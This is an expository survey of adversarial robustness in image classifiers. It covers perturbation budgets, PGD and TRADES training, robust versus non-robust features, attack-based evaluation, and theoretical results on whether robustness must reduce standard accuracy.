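# Standard and Adversarially Robust Models: The Features Each Relies On and Whether Robustness Must Cost Accuracy

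## Adversarial examples, robust training and the question of cost

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a label, such as "cat" or "truck". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which compute the label through many steps of simple arithmetic. The arithmetic uses adjustable numbers called weights, which a training program sets by correcting the network's errors on many labelled pictures. These networks classify new photographs very accurately, yet a change too slight for a person to notice can make them wrong. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) introduced the term "adversarial example" for an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model misclassifies it. The paper also found that other networks often misclassify an example built against one network, even if they have a different number of layers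 or were trained on different pictures, so the weakness does not come only from the accidents of a single training run.

Engineers can train a network to resist such changes, but the resulting robust model usually does worse on ordinary pictures. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. Their network classified 95.2% of unaltered test pictures correctly after ordinary training and 87.3% after robust training, a loss of about eight percentage points. Robust models still lose accuracy. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) reported an average loss of 3.5 to 17.5 points, depending on the dataset and the attack, compared with standard models of the same or a similar design. It remains an open question whether some of this loss is built into the task of recognising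 pictures or whether better data, networks and training could remove all of it.

### What the attacker may change

A claim of robustness means little without a limit on how much an attacker can change the input, since an attacker with no limit could replace a picture of a cat with one of a truck. This limit is called the perturbation budget, written ε, and it is measured using a norm, a rule for calculating the size of a change.

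The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. Digital photographs usually store each pixel's red, green and blue values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255 therefore lets the attacker raise or lower every colour value by up to eight of the original levels, about 3% of the range.

The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value. A common ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.5, with values scaled from 0 to 1. Each picture has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 values. Within that budget, an attacker can change every value by a little over two of its 256 levels, or change a single value by half its range.

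In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave a simple explanation of why such small changes do so much damage. A linear model multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have average size m and an attacker moves every value by ε in whichever direction raises the total, the total grows by ε·m·n. With 3,072 values and ε = 8/255, that is about 96m, the same as raising 96 values with weight m from black to full brightness, even though each value changes by only about 3% of its range. Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same build-up to occur in them.

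Under the usual threat model, the set of assumptions about the attacker, the attacker knows the whole network, including its weights. The budget should also be small enough that no permitted change alters the true label, as Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) explain in *RobustBench*. They acknowledge that resisting small ℓ∞ or ℓ2 changes is necessary but not sufficient for robustness in a wider sense, since a model that resists them may still fail when the picture is rotated.

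### Standard and adversarial training

Let x be a picture, y its correct label, θ the weights of the network and L a loss, a number that is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. Standard training looks for weights that make the average loss over the data small:

E[ L(θ, x, y) ]

Here E stands for the average over pictures and labels drawn from the data distribution. Adversarial training replaces the loss on each picture with the loss on the worst version of it that the budget allows:

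E[ max L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with the maximum over all changes δ of size at most ε

Adversarial training is called a "min-max" problem because it minimises, over the network's weights, the loss under the strongest permitted attack. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network. Mądry and his co-authors approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that changes the input in small steps to increase the loss and moves it back into the permitted region whenever a step takes it outside.

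One step of their training on CIFAR-10, with a budget of eight levels, runs as follows. The program takes a batch of labelled pictures and adds to each a random change within the budget. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which gives for every value the direction that makes the network more wrong. It moves every value two levels in that direction, then cuts back any value that now lies more than eight levels from the original. In symbols, with x′ for the altered picture and α for the step size:

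x′ ← clip( x′ + α · sign(gradient of L at x′) )

After seven such steps, the program stops changing the pictures and updates the weights. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to θ on the altered pictures, using their original labels, and shifts the weights to reduce that loss. Because the update slightly changes the network, the program has to search for attacks again for the next batch.

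Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, justifies updating the weights at the altered picture. If the loss is smooth, the gradient at the worst perturbation gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Real networks have kinks, however, and seven steps find only an approximate maximum. Mądry and colleagues still saw the adversarial loss fall steadily in practice, but the approximation could account for part of the drop in accuracy.

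A widely used variant, TRADES, starts from a different way of counting errors. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split robust error, the share of pictures on which some permitted change produces a wrong answer, into two parts. Natural error is the share that the model gets wrong with no attack at all. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lies within ε of its decision boundary, the border where its answer flips. The TRADES loss has a term for each:

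L(θ, x, y) + β · max KL( p(x′) ‖ p(x) )

Here p(x) is the list of probabilities that the network assigns to the labels, x′ ranges over the permitted versions of x, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two such lists are and equals zero when they agree. Zhang and his co-authors wrote 1/λ where later work, such as *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020), writes β, and in their main experiments they set it to 1 or 6. The penalty compares the network's predictions on x and x′ and needs no correct label, so unlabelled pictures can be used for that part of training. Raising β generally increases robust accuracy and lowers standard accuracy, so a new method has not improved the tradeoff if it gains robust accuracy only by losing as much standard accuracy as raising β would.

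### Robust and non-robust features

Both losses reward a network for finding patterns that go with the label, but they reward different patterns. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, made this precise for tasks with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. A feature, in their sense, is any function f that turns a picture into a number; how "furry" a picture looks is one of their examples. They shift and scale each feature so that its mean is 0 and its variance 1. A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if it correlates with the label on unaltered data:

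E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ

It is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above zero, if the correlation survives the worst permitted change to each picture:

E[ min y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, with the minimum over all permitted δ

A useful but non-robust feature meets the usefulness condition for some ρ clearly above zero, but does not meet the robustness condition for any γ ≥ 0. It is usually called a "non-robust feature" for short, and a robustly useful feature is called a "robust feature".

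Suppose a classifier must tell cats (+1) from dogs (−1), with equal numbers of each and errors equally common in both. Ear shape, scored +1 for pointed and −1 for drooping, matches the label in 85 of 100 pictures, so its correlation with the label is 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.70. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to eight levels can flip the score in five of those 85. Ear shape is a robust feature because its correlation is still 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60 after the attack. Suppose also that cat photographs carry a faint grain, two levels high and invisible to people, and that dog photographs carry the opposite grain. If the grain matches the label in 95 of 100 pictures, its correlation is 0.90, higher than that of ear shape. But the same attacker can replace the grain in any picture with the opposite one, which lowers its worst-case correlation to −1.

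Standard training rewards a model for using the grain, while adversarial training penalizes it for doing so. If the model is left with only ear shape, its standard accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. The example also shows that whether a feature is "non-robust" depends on the attacker's budget. The same grain would count as robust against an attacker who can change each pixel by at most one level.

The definitions are broader than the intuition behind them. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that adding a robust, predictive pattern to a fragile, useless one can produce a feature that meets the formal definition of "useful but non-robust". The combined feature predicts the label and an attacker can reverse its prediction, but its fragile part carries no information about the class. They also acknowledge that some adversarial examples arise without any non-robust features. Experiments are therefore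 needed to determine whether real photographs contain fragile patterns that are informative on their own.

### How researchers measure robust accuracy

Most of the evidence comes from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. CIFAR-100 has the same number of images as CIFAR-10, at the same size, but in 100 classes. ImageNet, in its usual form, has more than a million larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

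Standard accuracy is easy to measure. Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that a model classifies correctly under every permitted change, and checking every change is computationally intractable. Researchers instead run an attack and count the pictures that the model still classifies correctly. This gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, because another attack might succeed where this one failed, and weaker attacks give higher estimates.

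For years, weak attacks misled researchers about how well defences worked. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at a leading conference and found that seven appeared strong because attackers could not use their gradients. Some defences put a non-differentiable operation in front of the network, so that the gradient was missing or wrong; others added randomness. Adversarial examples still existed, but gradient-based attacks failed to find them. By substituting a smooth approximation for the non-differentiable operation, averaging over the randomness or reformulating the search, they broke six of the seven defences completely and the other in part. They found no such fault in the adversarial training of Mądry and his co-authors.

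Gradients can also vanish by accident. If a network's raw outputs are very large, its confidence in the correct label rounds to 100% and the gradient of the usual loss rounds to zero, although dividing all the outputs by a constant would change none of its decisions. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built AutoAttack to avoid such traps. It combines four attacks:

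- a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and uses the ordinary loss;
- the same method with a loss that rescaling the outputs cannot affect;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error;
- Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients.

A model fails on a picture if any of the four attacks succeeds. Croce and Hein ran all four on 49 published models, and all but one scored below the figure in the original paper, 13 of them by more than ten percentage points. One model with a published robust accuracy of 31.4% scored zero, although testing it with only the first attack on the list would have given 89%.

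RobustBench, Croce and colleagues' public leaderboard, uses AutoAttack to score models at fixed perturbation budgets: 8/255 in ℓ∞ for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in ℓ∞ for ImageNet. Its maintainers exclude models with zero gradients, random outputs or an optimisation loop at test time, because no standard attack reliably measures their robustness, and they mark models that used extra training data. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) describes AttackBench, which ranks the attacks themselves. It gives each gradient-based attack a fixed number of queries and measures how close it comes to the best result that any tested attack achieved.

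### Where the cost could come from

The accuracy cost has three possible sources, and they can operate together.

The data distribution itself may make robust classifiers less accurate. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) argue that the best standard classifier and the best robust classifier can rely on different features even with infinite data. Such a loss of accuracy is intrinsic, meaning that more data, larger networks or better training would not remove it. A proof can establish an intrinsic loss for a distribution that someone has written down. Nobody can write down the distribution of photographs, so the closest substitute for a proof is an accuracy gap between standard and robust classifiers that levels off above zero while data, networks and methods all keep improving. Refuting an intrinsic loss is simpler, because one classifier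 that matched the best standard accuracy and kept it under attack would be enough. People are the usual example offered of such a classifier, but Tsipras et al. note that people score below networks on some benchmarks, perhaps because they ignore the brittle patterns that networks use.

Another possibility is that an accurate and robust classifier exists, but the training set is too small to identify it or the network is too small to represent it. Robust classification needs more data and a larger network than standard classification does. For example, a straight line may separate two groups of points but cut through the boxes of radius ε around them, so that only a more complicated boundary can separate the boxes. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) supports this explanation and attributes the conflict in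 some earlier proofs to the restricted classes of models they consider. Strong evidence for it would be an accuracy gap between the robust and standard models that shrinks as researchers add pictures or enlarge the network while keeping the training method fixed. The standard model must get the same additions, because they may raise its accuracy too.

The remaining possible cause of the lower standard accuracy is the training method. PGD only approximates the worst case, and adversarial training applies the same perturbation budget to every image, including those close to another class. If the method is the cause, training the same network on the same data with a different procedure should raise standard accuracy without reducing robust accuracy under a strong attack. Raising one at the expense of the other would show only that the procedure had changed the balance between them.

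Standard and robust models use different features, but this does not establish why robust models are less accurate. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026), summarizing earlier explanations, links the trade-off between robustness and accuracy closely to the features a model learns, which is compatible with three explanations. The discarded non-robust features may hold information about the label that no robust feature can replace, which would make the loss of accuracy intrinsic. Robust replacements may exist but require more training images or a larger network to learn. Or adversarial training may discard patterns that a better method could have kept and used safely.

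## Theory: data distributions on which robustness must cost accuracy

Tsipras and colleagues proved in 2018 that robustness must reduce accuracy on a simple data distribution. The proof is sound for that distribution, but researchers have since disputed whether real photographs share the properties it needs. Researchers still cite the result as evidence about photographs. Bunzel, for instance, credits it with showing that the trade-off is inherent and not merely a result of poor training.

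### One strong feature and many weak ones

In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input consists of d + 1 numbers:

x₁ = y with probability p, and −y with probability 1 − p

x₂, …, x_{d+1} ~ N(ηy, 1), independently of one another

N(ηy, 1) is the normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1. Because η is small, each of the d features after x₁ is almost useless alone. We call x₁ the strong feature and the others the weak features.

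With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature has the same sign as the label only 51.2% of the time. The average of all 10,000 weak features has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 1/√10,000 = 0.01, so its mean is three standard deviations from zero. A classifier that ignores the strong feature and predicts the label from the sign of this average is therefore right about 99.9% of the time.

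Now suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to ε = 0.06, which is small compared with the noise in each weak feature (standard deviation 1). The attacker subtracts 0.06y from every weak feature, which moves the mean from 0.03y to −0.03y. The weak features then have the distribution they would have if the input belonged to the other class, and the averaging classifier is right about 0.1% of the time. The attacker can move the strong feature from 1 to 0.94 but cannot change its sign, so a classifier that uses only the strong feature scores 95% with or without the attack.

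The Bayes classifier picks the more probable label for each input, which makes it the most accurate classifier possible. In this example, it combines the strong feature with the average of the weak ones. Its accuracy is about 99.95% on clean data but only about 0.6% after the attacker shifts the weak features.

Tsipras and his co-authors also worked out what training would produce on this distribution for linear classifiers with a support vector machine's loss, unlimited data, η of at least 4/√d and p of at most 0.975. Ordinary training produces a classifier with more than 99% standard accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training gives every weak feature a weight of zero, and the resulting classifier has standard and robust accuracy of p. It ignores the weak features because a unit of weight on one raises the average score for the correct label by η, but the attacker can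 lower that score by ε, which is larger than η. They saw a similar threshold when they trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten 5s from 7s. The standard classifier used even pixels that barely correlated with the label, whereas the adversarially trained one gave no weight to pixels below a certain correlation.

### The proof

The theorem goes further than these particular classifiers. If a classifier has standard accuracy of at least 1 − δ on this distribution, with p at least ½ and below 1, then against an attacker with ε ≥ 2η

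robust accuracy ≤ pδ / (1 − p)

The bound holds for every function from inputs to labels, so the cost is intrinsic. (Morris and colleagues describe it as a result about linear classifiers, which is too narrow.)

For the proof, consider an attacker who always subtracts 2ηy from every weak feature. This attacker gives the weak features exactly the distribution that belongs to the opposite label. Clean or attacked, then, every input is of one of four kinds: the strong feature points to +1 or to −1, and the weak features come from the distribution for +1 or from the one for −1. In two of these kinds the strong and weak features agree, and in the other two they conflict. For a given classifier, define two numbers:

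- a is the probability that the classifier answers against both when they agree, added up over the two kinds of agreement;
- b is the probability that it sides with the strong feature when they conflict, added up over the two kinds of conflict.

On clean data the weak features always come from the correct class. The strong feature agrees with them with probability p, and the classifier then errs if it answers against both. With probability 1 − p the strong feature is wrong, and the classifier errs if it sides with it. Since the two labels are equally common,

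standard error = ½ [ p·a + (1 − p)·b ]

Under attack the weak features always come from the wrong class. With probability p the strong feature is right and conflicts with them, so siding with it gives the correct answer. With probability 1 − p everything points to the wrong class, and the classifier is right only if it answers against both. Other attackers might do more damage, so

robust accuracy ≤ ½ [ (1 − p)·a + p·b ]

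Because p is at least ½, 1 − p is no larger than p²/(1 − p). Putting p²/(1 − p) in its place gives

robust accuracy ≤ p/(1 − p) × ½ [ p·a + (1 − p)·b ] = p/(1 − p) × standard error

and the standard error is at most δ, which completes the proof.

The factor p/(1 − p) limits how much robust accuracy a classifier can gain for each point of standard accuracy it gives up. With p = 0.95, the factor is 19, because the strong and weak features conflict in 5% of clean data and 95% of attacked data. A classifier that follows the strong feature in more of these conflicts therefore gains up to 19 points of robust accuracy for each point of standard accuracy it loses. At 99% standard accuracy it can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and at 96% at most 76%. Robust accuracy can never exceed standard accuracy, so the two limits meet at 95%, which is what the strong feature achieves alone. The unavoidable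 loss of standard accuracy in this example is from 99.95% to 95%, or just under five percentage points.

### A mismatch between two ways of measuring distance

Ilyas and colleagues express the same idea geometrically. In their model each class is a bell-shaped cloud of points, x ~ N(yμ, Σ), where μ is the centre of the class +1 and the covariance matrix Σ describes how far the clouds spread in each direction. A learner estimates μ and Σ by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the values that make the data most probable, and then classifies x by the sign of xᵀΣ⁻¹μ. The factor Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to steps in directions where the data vary little. Distance measured with this weighting is called Mahalanobis distance. The size of the attacker's perturbation is limited in the ℓ2 norm, which weights all directions equally. A direction is fragile when a step along it is small in the ℓ2 norm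 but large in Mahalanobis distance.

Suppose, for example, that the two classes centre on (1, 0.3) and (−1, −0.3), and that both have a standard deviation of 1 horizontally and 0.1 vertically. The centres are six standard deviations apart vertically and two apart horizontally, so vertical position separates the classes much better. The standard classifier gives vertical position 30 times as much weight per unit of distance and is 99.9% accurate. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 can move a point by five vertical standard deviations, which reduces accuracy to about 6%.

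Ilyas and his co-authors proved that robust training, up to some limit on ε and in a slightly simplified form of the problem, still learns the true μ but replaces Σ with

Σ_robust = ½Σ + (1/λ)·I + √( Σ/λ + Σ²/4 )

Here I is the identity matrix, representing equal spread in every direction, and λ shrinks as the budget grows. With λ = 2, the variances in the example change from 1 and 0.01 to 1.87 and 0.58. The classifier now weights the two directions almost equally, and it scores about 90% on clean points and 72% under the attack. Robust training has combined the data's measure with the attacker's, and the classifier relies less on its most informative direction. They also showed that, for a fixed total variance, the extra loss under attack is smallest when the clouds spread equally in all directions, because the two measures then match.

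*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) reports a similar tradeoff for a more complex kind of model, the linear transformer, which is a simplified form of the network design behind current language models. With unlimited data and no attacker, training brings these networks to the lowest possible error. Adversarial training with any attack budget above zero leaves their standard error higher than this minimum, except in one special case. Limited capacity does not explain the difference, since the same networks can reach the minimum.

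However, robustness does not always reduce accuracy when the data contain non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues describe distributions very similar to their own in which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists. Many other classifiers are also perfectly accurate on that data, and training with any standard loss leads to one that an attacker can fool, so only robust training finds the robust one. Here the standard model relies on non-robust features and the robust model does not, but both are perfectly accurate.

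### Which assumptions create the cost

Three properties of the Tsipras distribution produce its trade-off between robustness and accuracy. First, the strong feature is imperfect. If p were 1, it would always predict the label correctly, even under attack, and robustness would not reduce accuracy. Second, the weak features contain information about the label that the strong feature lacks. Third, the attacker can perturb the weak features enough to reverse their correlation with the label.

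The accuracy lost to robustness depends on the size of the attacker's budget. Suppose the attacker in the worked example could change each feature by only 0.01 instead of 0.06. The mean of the weak features would then fall from 0.03 to 0.02, still two standard deviations above zero, and the averaging classifier would be right 97.7% of the time under attack, compared with 95% for the strong feature. A robust model could therefore keep the weak features and avoid most of the loss in standard accuracy.

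The model is also unbalanced, because its weak features together predict the label almost perfectly. Wang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Decoder-free Robustness Disentanglement without (Additional) Supervision*, objected that this suggests a classifier could reach the best accuracy from non-robust features alone, which did not match their experiments. They proposed a variant with seven features, each of which independently matches the label 80% of the time. Three have size 1 and four have size 0.01. An attacker with a budget of 0.02 can reverse the four small features but not the large ones.

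The best standard classifier takes a majority vote of all seven features and is right 96.7% of the time. The best robust classifier takes a vote of the three large features and is right 89.6% of the time, so robustness lowers accuracy by about seven points. (Wang and his co-authors give 94.4% and 88.0%, but their sum counts some errors more than once, so these figures are only lower bounds.) A vote of the four small features alone, with ties broken at random, would also be right 89.6% of the time. The robust classifier is less accurate because it loses half of the evidence. If the small features had only repeated the information in the large ones, a robust model could have ignored them without losing accuracy.

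The trade-off can also disappear if we change what counts as an attack. *Generalization of Neural Combinatorial Solvers Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2021) reports that Suggala and colleagues proved in 2019 that no trade-off exists if a margin separates the classes, or if attackers may make only changes that leave the Bayes classifier's prediction the same. The Tsipras model meets neither condition, because its classes overlap and the attacker's shift nearly always changes the Bayes classifier's prediction.

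The restriction on attackers removes the trade-off in theory by excluding the attacks that engineers worry about. If invisible patterns in photographs really do predict the label, the Bayes classifier uses them. A change that reversed those patterns in a picture of a cat could then alter the Bayes classifier's answer. In that case it would not count as an attack, even though every person would still see a cat. The condition that a margin separates the classes is more useful, because researchers can at least look for such a margin in real data.

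### People as proof that both goals are attainable

*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) sets out the argument from human vision, which is accurate enough to supply the labels for image datasets and is not affected by small changes to the pixels. On this view, the mathematics of the Tsipras distribution may be sound, but the distribution is a poor model of vision.

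Besides pointing to the lower human scores on some benchmarks, Tsipras and colleagues replied that even if a perfect classifier exists, the best current networks may owe some of their accuracy to non-robust features. Robust training would still make those networks less accurate by taking these features away. But this reply considerably weakens the case for an unavoidable tradeoff, because if a perfect robust classifier exists, the loss of accuracy is not intrinsic and comes from the difficulty of finding that classifier.

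The lower human scores are harder to answer. The example of people shows that a robust classifier can be at least as accurate as they are, but not how much more accurate a standard one could be. If people were right on 95% of some set of pictures and a standard network on 99%, human robustness would be compatible with an unavoidable accuracy loss of up to four points. The labels complicate the comparison because people chose them, so human accuracy on a benchmark is partly agreement with other humans. The example does make a large unavoidable loss implausible on easy pictures of everyday objects, where people hardly ever make mistakes. It also assumes that people resist small pixel changes, which experimenters have tested (a later section covers their results).

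### How far apart the classes are in real datasets

A more direct test measures the distance between pictures of different classes. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) call a distribution r-separated if any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart. They proved that every r-separated distribution has a classifier with 100% robust accuracy at budget r. This classifier assigns each input to the nearest class, measured by the distance to that class's closest possible member. An unaltered input is at least 2r from every other class, so after a change of size r it is still within r of its own class and at least r from the others, and the classifier gives the same answer.

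In four datasets, they then measured the ℓ∞ distance from each training picture to the nearest one with a different label. MNIST contains handwritten digits, SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet groups some of the ImageNet classes into nine broad kinds of animal. As a control, they repeated the measurement with random labels.

| Dataset | Twice the usual budget | Smallest distance, true labels | Smallest distance, random labels |
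|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.200 | 0.737 | 0.231 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.125 |
| SVHN | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.012 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.000 |

With the true labels, every distance exceeds twice the budget. The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet leave out a few images, such as duplicates labeled once as a cat and once as a dog. Distances from test images to training images of another class were slightly larger. Yang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off in image classification is not intrinsic. They added that the Tsipras theorem requires a budget at least as large as the gap between the class means, whereas real budgets are much smaller than the separation they measured.

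The measurements are not enough to support that conclusion. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the smallest distance exceeds twice the budget even with random labels, and no classifier could predict random labels on new images. On these datasets, the test mostly detects that any two images differ a great deal in at least one pixel.

A sample from the Tsipras distribution would also pass the separation test. In the worked example, two inputs differ in each weak feature by a random amount with a standard deviation of about 1.4. In a sample of 60,000 inputs, the largest difference across the 10,000 features would almost certainly exceed 4 for every pair. That is more than thirty times 0.12, which is twice the budget, yet the theorem proves that no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust on this distribution. The comparison with the theorem also confuses the distance between the nearest two pictures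 with the distance between the class means. The class means can be very close together even when the nearest two pictures are far apart.

Yang and his co-authors acknowledge part of this. They write that measurements on finite datasets do not establish perfect accuracy and robustness on the whole distribution, and that to conclude this they would need to assume the images represent it well. Their results do show that the existing training and test sets do not force a classifier to choose between accuracy and robustness.

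Their experiments with networks similarly show only that an ordinary network is flexible enough to be both accurate and robust on the pictures in these datasets. Networks trained on the test pictures reached 100.00% standard and 99.99% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and almost as much on MNIST and SVHN. Networks that had not seen the test pictures did far worse. After adversarial training, a CIFAR-10 network withstood attacks on about 93% of its training pictures but only 43.5% of the test pictures. Its standard accuracy was 83.5%, compared with 93.8% for a standard model.

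If robust models are less accurate because of the large difference between their training and test results, methods that help networks generalise should improve both standard and robust accuracy. Yang and colleagues tried dropout, which switches off randomly chosen parts of the network during training. On SVHN, dropout raised a TRADES model's standard accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and its robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. The standard model with dropout scored 96.7%, so the gap in standard accuracy between the two models shrank from 4.0 to 2.6 points. On CIFAR-10, dropout improved both of the TRADES model's scores by 1 to 2.5 points but left a gap of more than 7 points. The robust accuracies were measured with a ten-step PGD attack, and a stronger attack usually lowered them by 1 to 5 points.

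The clearest result came from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. With a perturbation budget of 0.1, the larger of two networks scored 99.6% after TRADES training and 99.5% after standard training, so robust training did not measurably reduce its accuracy. The TRADES-trained version also classified 98.7% of digits correctly under attack. The smaller network lost 1.7 points with the same training settings. Because the larger network had no such loss on the same digits, the data alone can't explain it.

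### How far a robust boundary has to move

Yang's theorem covers classes that never touch. In October 2026, Morris and colleagues studied two classes that overlap along their border and asked how far an attacker forces that border to move. They placed no limit on the shape of the classifier, and their main theorem also assumes unlimited data, so any loss of accuracy that remains is intrinsic to the problem.

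By "accuracy" they do not mean the share of correct answers. Let A₀ be the region of inputs that the Bayes classifier assigns to class 1, and let A_ε be the region that a classifier with the lowest possible robust error assigns to it. Their measure is the Hausdorff distance between the two regions: find the point of either region that lies farthest from the other region, and take that distance. They calculate it within a bounded part of the input space and call it geometric accuracy. It describes how far the robust boundary strays from the ideal one. The theorem gives two limits:

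distance between A_ε and A₀ ≤ C₀·√ε, if the border of A₀ may have corners

distance between A_ε and A₀ ≤ C₁·ε, if the border of A₀ is smooth

The constants depend on the data, the norm and the number of dimensions, but not on ε. Both bounds shrink to zero as ε does, and the bound for smooth borders shrinks faster.

The border moves because an attacker can push inputs near it across to the other side, and a longer border exposes more inputs. For small budgets, adversarial training therefore acts much like standard training with a penalty equal to ε times the length of the border. Rounding off a sharp corner to a radius r shortens the border, which reduces the penalty by an amount proportional to ε·r but adds errors proportional to r³. The two balance when r is proportional to √ε. On a disc, which has no corners, the penalty moves the border by an amount proportional to ε. Morris and her co-authors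 use these two examples to argue that nobody can improve on the √ε and ε rates. If so, the best robust classifier generally differs from the Bayes classifier even with unlimited data, and some loss of accuracy remains for any budget above zero.

The loss of accuracy can be much smaller than the shift in the border suggests. Suppose inputs are single numbers. Class 1 makes up 80% of them and has mean 1, class 0 makes up the rest and has mean −1, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The most accurate rule assigns every number above −0.693 to class 1. If an attacker can change each input by up to 0.1, the most robust rule lowers this threshold to −0.770. This shift of 0.077 reduces standard accuracy only from 88.79% to 88.75%, because the two classes are almost equally likely near the border and changing the label of an input there barely changes the chance of error. More generally, under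 the theorem's assumptions, moving the border by a small distance t increases the error rate by at most an amount proportional to t².

The result is consistent with the Tsipras theorem because its bounds do not apply to the Tsipras model. Morris and colleagues assume that each class has a continuous density and that the difference between the densities grows steadily with distance from the border. The strong feature in the Tsipras model takes only two values, so it has no density. The two results also agree for small perturbations, since most of the accuracy loss in the Tsipras example had disappeared at ε = 0.01.

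In CIFAR-10 experiments by Tsipras and colleagues, standard accuracy did fall further as the budget grew. It was 92.2% after standard training, and 89.6%, 86.5% and 79.6% after adversarial training with ℓ∞ budgets of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. Each doubling of the budget slightly more than doubled the drop in accuracy. However, these results come from real networks trained on a limited dataset, while the theorem concerns the best possible classifier.

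The bounds of Morris and colleagues do not yet give a usable number for photographs. Two of the three had earlier proved a limit of order ε^{1/(d+2)} for d dimensions, which stays close to 1 at any realistic budget for the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture. The new rates do not depend on d, but the constant for smooth borders grows in proportion to d. At a budget of 8/255, d·ε is about 96, while no two pictures differ by more than 1 in the ℓ∞ norm. The bound therefore permits any border unless the rest of the constant is below about one hundredth. Their version for finite training sets requires at least on the order of ε^{−1.5d} examples, which for CIFAR-10 at the same budget is a number with more than 6,900 digits.

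## Theory: costs that come from too little data or too small a model

On the distribution that Tsipras and colleagues analysed, robustness lowers accuracy even with unlimited data. On most of the distributions in this section, a classifier that is both accurate and robust exists, and the tradeoff comes from scarce data or too simple a model.

### Learning a robust classifier can take more examples

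Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved that robust learning can need many more examples than standard learning. Their model has two equally common classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and inputs made of d numbers:

x ~ N(yμ, σ²I)

The classes have centres μ and −μ, and each number in an input has independent noise with standard deviation σ. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) sets the squared length of μ to d and σ to (n₀d)^{1/4}, where n₀ is roughly the number of examples needed for useful standard accuracy. The learner multiplies each training input by its label and averages the results to get the weights w. It predicts the sign of wᵀx for a new input x.

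With n₀ = 10, d = 10 million, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.25 and μ = (1, 1, …, 1), the noise has a standard deviation of 100, so each number alone matches the label's sign only 50.4% of the time. A classifier that knew μ would add up all the numbers. Its score for the correct label averages 10 million, with a standard deviation of about 316,000. An attacker can lower that score by at most 2.5 million, so this classifier is almost never wrong, with or without an attack.

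A learner with ten examples gets weights that are mostly noise. Each is 1 plus a random error with a standard deviation of about 32. On a new input, the score for the correct label still averages 10 million, but its standard deviation is now also about 10 million, so the classifier is right 84% of the time. The attacker moves every number in the input by 0.25 against the sign of its weight, which makes the errors in the weights add up instead of largely canceling out as they do on ordinary inputs. Since the weights now have an average size of about 25, this lowers the score by 63 million, and robust accuracy falls to almost zero.

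More examples shrink those errors. For this case the formulas of Carmon and colleagues give:

| Labelled examples | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84.1% | 0.0% |
| 100 | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 400 | 100.0% | 46% |
| 625 | 100.0% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 100.0% | 99.9% |

Robust accuracy becomes high at around 625 examples, which is 62.5 times n₀. In general, this factor is about ε²√(d/n₀), here 0.0625 × 1,000, and it grows without limit as the dimension d increases.

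Schmidt and colleagues proved that every learning algorithm needs extra examples to be robust, whatever its computing power. In their proof, they draw each coordinate of μ at random from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. After ten examples with so much noise, the best estimate of each coordinate is close to zero, typically about 0.03 in size, and the largest of the ten million estimates is about 0.17. An attacker with a budget of 0.25 can therefore subtract the whole estimate from inputs of class +1 and add it to inputs of class −1. The two classes are then indistinguishable given the information about μ in the examples, so any classifier is right at most half the time on average. A robust classifier still exists, because the true centres are much too far apart for the attacker to merge them, but ten examples do not contain enough information to find it.

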